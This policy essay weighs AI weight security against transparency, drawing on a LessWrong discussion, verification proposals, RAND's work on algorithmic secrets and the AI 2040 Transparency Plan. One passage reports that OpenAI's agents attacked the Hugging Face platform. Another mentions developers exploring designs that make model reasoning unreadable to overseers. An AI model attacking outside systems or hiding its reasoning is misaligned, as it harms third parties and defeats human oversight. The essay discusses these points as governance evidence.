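| | X plans for the worst | X can see Y's real figures |
|---|---|---|
| Y has X's weights | 10 months (20%) | 40 months (80%) |
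| Y does not have them | 22 months (64%) | 58 months (86%) |

In an example designed to show the value of security, securing the weights adds 12 months to the window that X plans for, while seeing Y's real position adds 30.

That result depends on Y having few chips. If Y had as many as X, it would need only eight months with the stolen weights, and visibility would confirm X's fears. Securing the weights would then give X 26 months instead of eight. Visibility therefore helps less, and weight security more, the closer the rival is to X.

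Another commenter in the thread thought the real choice was when to adopt extreme security. They argued that companies would build the first dangerous model for commercial reasons whether or not someone could steal it, and that tightening security after a theft would be too late to protect the lead. A commenter on *Dan Braun's Shortform* likewise thought the situation would be much worse if several actors stole a powerful AI, but that careful control of the models might still prevent disaster.

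### Counting weapons without handing them over

habryka uses nuclear arms control as an example of visibility calming a race. If each side can verify how many weapons the other has, neither has to plan for the worst. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

The comparison fails if the only way to see a rival's model is to steal it. As a reply in the thread pointed out, a country can count its opponent's warheads without acquiring them, but it can't steal a model without acquiring it. Owning more warheads does little to help a country build more, whereas a model that does AI research helps build the next one. Extra warheads also add almost nothing once a country has several thousand, while a country that stole a model and didn't use it to go further might fall badly behind.

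The research point persuaded habryka, who called it an important argument against proliferation. He still expected computing power to matter more than weights. That would make AI more like nuclear weapons, because a thief can't copy chips.

One commenter suggested that rivals could give each other limited query access to their best models, which would show roughly how strong the models were without handing over the weights. According to habryka, this would bring much of the benefit if it worked. But a country could not easily tell whether it was querying its rival's strongest model, or whether the rival had deliberately weakened the answers.

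Researchers have looked for ways around this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments such as the United States and China could check on each other.

- Inspectors find and count the AI chips, then install cameras to make sure none leave.
- Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun some of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.
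- To test a model, both sides run it in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code they have both approved, and confirm that its weights match those in everyday use.

The last check makes it hard to substitute a weaker model, and the chip records make it hard to train a stronger one in secret. Neither shows that a model is performing as well as it can in a test. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

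Several of these checks depend on weight security. If an agreement limits how countries use their strongest models, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch it closely. A stolen copy could run anywhere, beyond the reach of the agreement. Scher and Thiergart list weight security among the tools that governments must start on early. They think most of the others need years of research, though physical inspections could replace some of them.

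Critics can find support in the same paper. Scher and Thiergart note that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls on chips and very strong security kept the United States ahead. A government that believed this would have less reason to negotiate, and its rivals would have more reason to worry.

### How secrecy spreads

Some people who want secure weights also want to keep much more secret. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an influential essay on competition with China, argues that companies need years to prepare to protect their weights, but that protecting their algorithmic secrets is more urgent and should have begun "yesterday". In the LessWrong thread, one commenter proposed placing government inspectors inside AI companies while keeping the exact state of AI progress classified, because public knowledge could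 raise international tension and invite theft or terrorism.

Critics worry that such rules would harm public decisions. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a 2026 proposal for a monitored slowdown by the United States and China, a small group of officials would have to decide which models and methods were too dangerous. The only experts with current information would work for the companies those officials were trying to regulate. Academics and rival companies could not point out mistakes because they would not have seen the evidence.

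Companies and evaluators have recently withheld such information, but for different reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic redacted the caveats to its security controls because they could help a thief. This is the clearest case of weight security leading directly to secrecy. Anthropic also had METR redact evidence about how fast its research was going because it feared that the details could speed up other developers, which is a reason to protect methods.

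In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. But the article criticized weak evaluation and the lack of any duty to listen to evaluators. Stronger rules could fix both problems without weakening security for any model's weights.

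The break-in at Hugging Face shows what the public gains from hearing about incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July, people publicly debated whether AI companies should slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* covers proposals for a global slowdown and the blogger's doubts that one company could slow progress much alone. If OpenAI had kept the attack secret, outsiders could not have used it as evidence for or against such proposals.

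A company can hide four things, and the reasons for hiding each are different.

| What a company might hide | What a rival gains by learning it | Who else needs to know | What secrecy restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Almost nobody | Access to the machines that hold them |
| Algorithmic insights | Faster, cheaper training | Researchers who check whether a new method is safe | Conversation, publication, travel |
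| Capabilities | Knowledge of who is ahead and what is possible | Officials, the public, rival governments | Test results and outside evaluations |
| Incidents | Little, unless a weakness remains unfixed | Anyone the next incident could harm | What staff and investigators may report |

Revealing a capability helps rivals somewhat, because it shows them which research direction works and makes it easier for them to raise money to pursue it. But a test score reveals much less than the weights do, and a company can publish the score without explaining how it built the model.

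Weak security can also cause secrecy. As tlevin acknowledged, a company with a model that could do nearly all AI research would have good reason not to announce it at once if the model were poorly protected against theft. The announcement would show every intelligence service where to look. A company that trusted its security could be more open about what its models can do.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that companies both secure their weights before building stronger models and disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, even for models they keep private. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, so it does not ask companies to share everything. A list of governance measures on the website of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also includes both weights and algorithmic secrets that are hard to steal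 and mandatory reports on capabilities, auditors inside companies and protection for whistleblowers.

### Why ideas are harder to protect

Protecting algorithmic insights is the main way security could spread from a few servers to everything a company says. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that acquired 18 months' worth of insights could do nearly five times as much with the same chips. In tlevin's example, this would almost make up for Y's shortage of chips, though X would still have the same insights and five times the hardware. A government that fears a close race therefore has a serious reason to want insights protected too.

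The researchers identified 44 ways to steal insights and proposed five security levels for protecting them, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. The experts the researchers consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest.

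The main defence is compartmentalisation, which is ordinary good practice at the two lowest levels. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need isolated, shielded facilities and intensive vetting, and to restrict remote work, travel and communication. They think these measures will probably conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because companies can protect an asset that people carry in their heads only by limiting what those people do and say.

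A company can protect its weights without protecting its insights to the same degree. Protecting its insights does require protecting its weights, since a thief can learn some of its methods from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 protection of its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Such a company would guard its models against most state operations while its researchers talked and published much as they do now.

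Miles Brundage's advice to leave most algorithmic secrets unprotected would have a similar result. But a foreign state would learn the methods, and with enough chips it could use them to train its own model without stealing anything. Someone who thinks this unacceptable will want the stricter rules and will find it harder to promise openness.

### Locked weights and open research

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes furthest in combining strong security with openness. Its preferred version protects the weights against the strongest states but makes nearly all research public, including code and algorithms. Companies would train models in monitored data centres, where weights, activations and some training data would stay in a database that no human could read directly. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on the newest models and study the results. American and Chinese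 auditors would check that both countries kept to the agreement.

Requiring companies to share their algorithms would also answer the argument about a bigger prize, because a company would gain little by discovering one first. The plan gives the example of models whose written reasoning people can read, which helps with safety. Each company now has a reason to explore designs that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, each company could see that nobody else was exploring such designs, and any advantage it gained from them would reach its competitors at once.

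Publication would help secret projects elsewhere. The plan includes very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

- about 67% if nearly all research is public;
- about 47% if researchers work inside a secure boundary, may go home, and release only filtered reports;
- about 14% if researchers have to stay inside and cannot communicate with anyone outside.

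Its supporters prefer the first because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They also doubt that anyone could protect algorithms to SL5 and would rather slow the discovery of new algorithms.

Openness on this scale makes the weights harder to guard. The plan would cap data leaving the research centres at about one megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance could steal a two-terabyte model in about 23 days, compared with 2,000 days under the one-gigabyte daily limit in the previous section's example. The public would receive a copy of everything that left, so a theft on that scale would be conspicuous, but a thief who hid the weights in a tenth of the traffic would need less than eight months. A company that only wanted to publish test results and incident reports could keep a much tighter cap.

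The two sides therefore disagree about whether companies and governments can secure weights while keeping capabilities visible. This is probably technically possible, at least for test scores, incident reports and supervised outside testing, since none of these require anyone to copy the weights. Verification between rival states is much less certain, because most of the tools don't exist yet and the version in *AI 2040* depends on a treaty that nobody has negotiated.

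Officials who took over a company's security during an emergency could classify its capabilities and incidents along with its weights, and would have little time to decide what the public should still see. A company that starts earlier can decide this in advance and publish rules that set a fixed deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities and give auditors a standing right to test unreleased models. The larger doubt is whether companies will write such rules and keep them under pressure. Critics who expect them to fail have good reason to oppose hardening without such rules.
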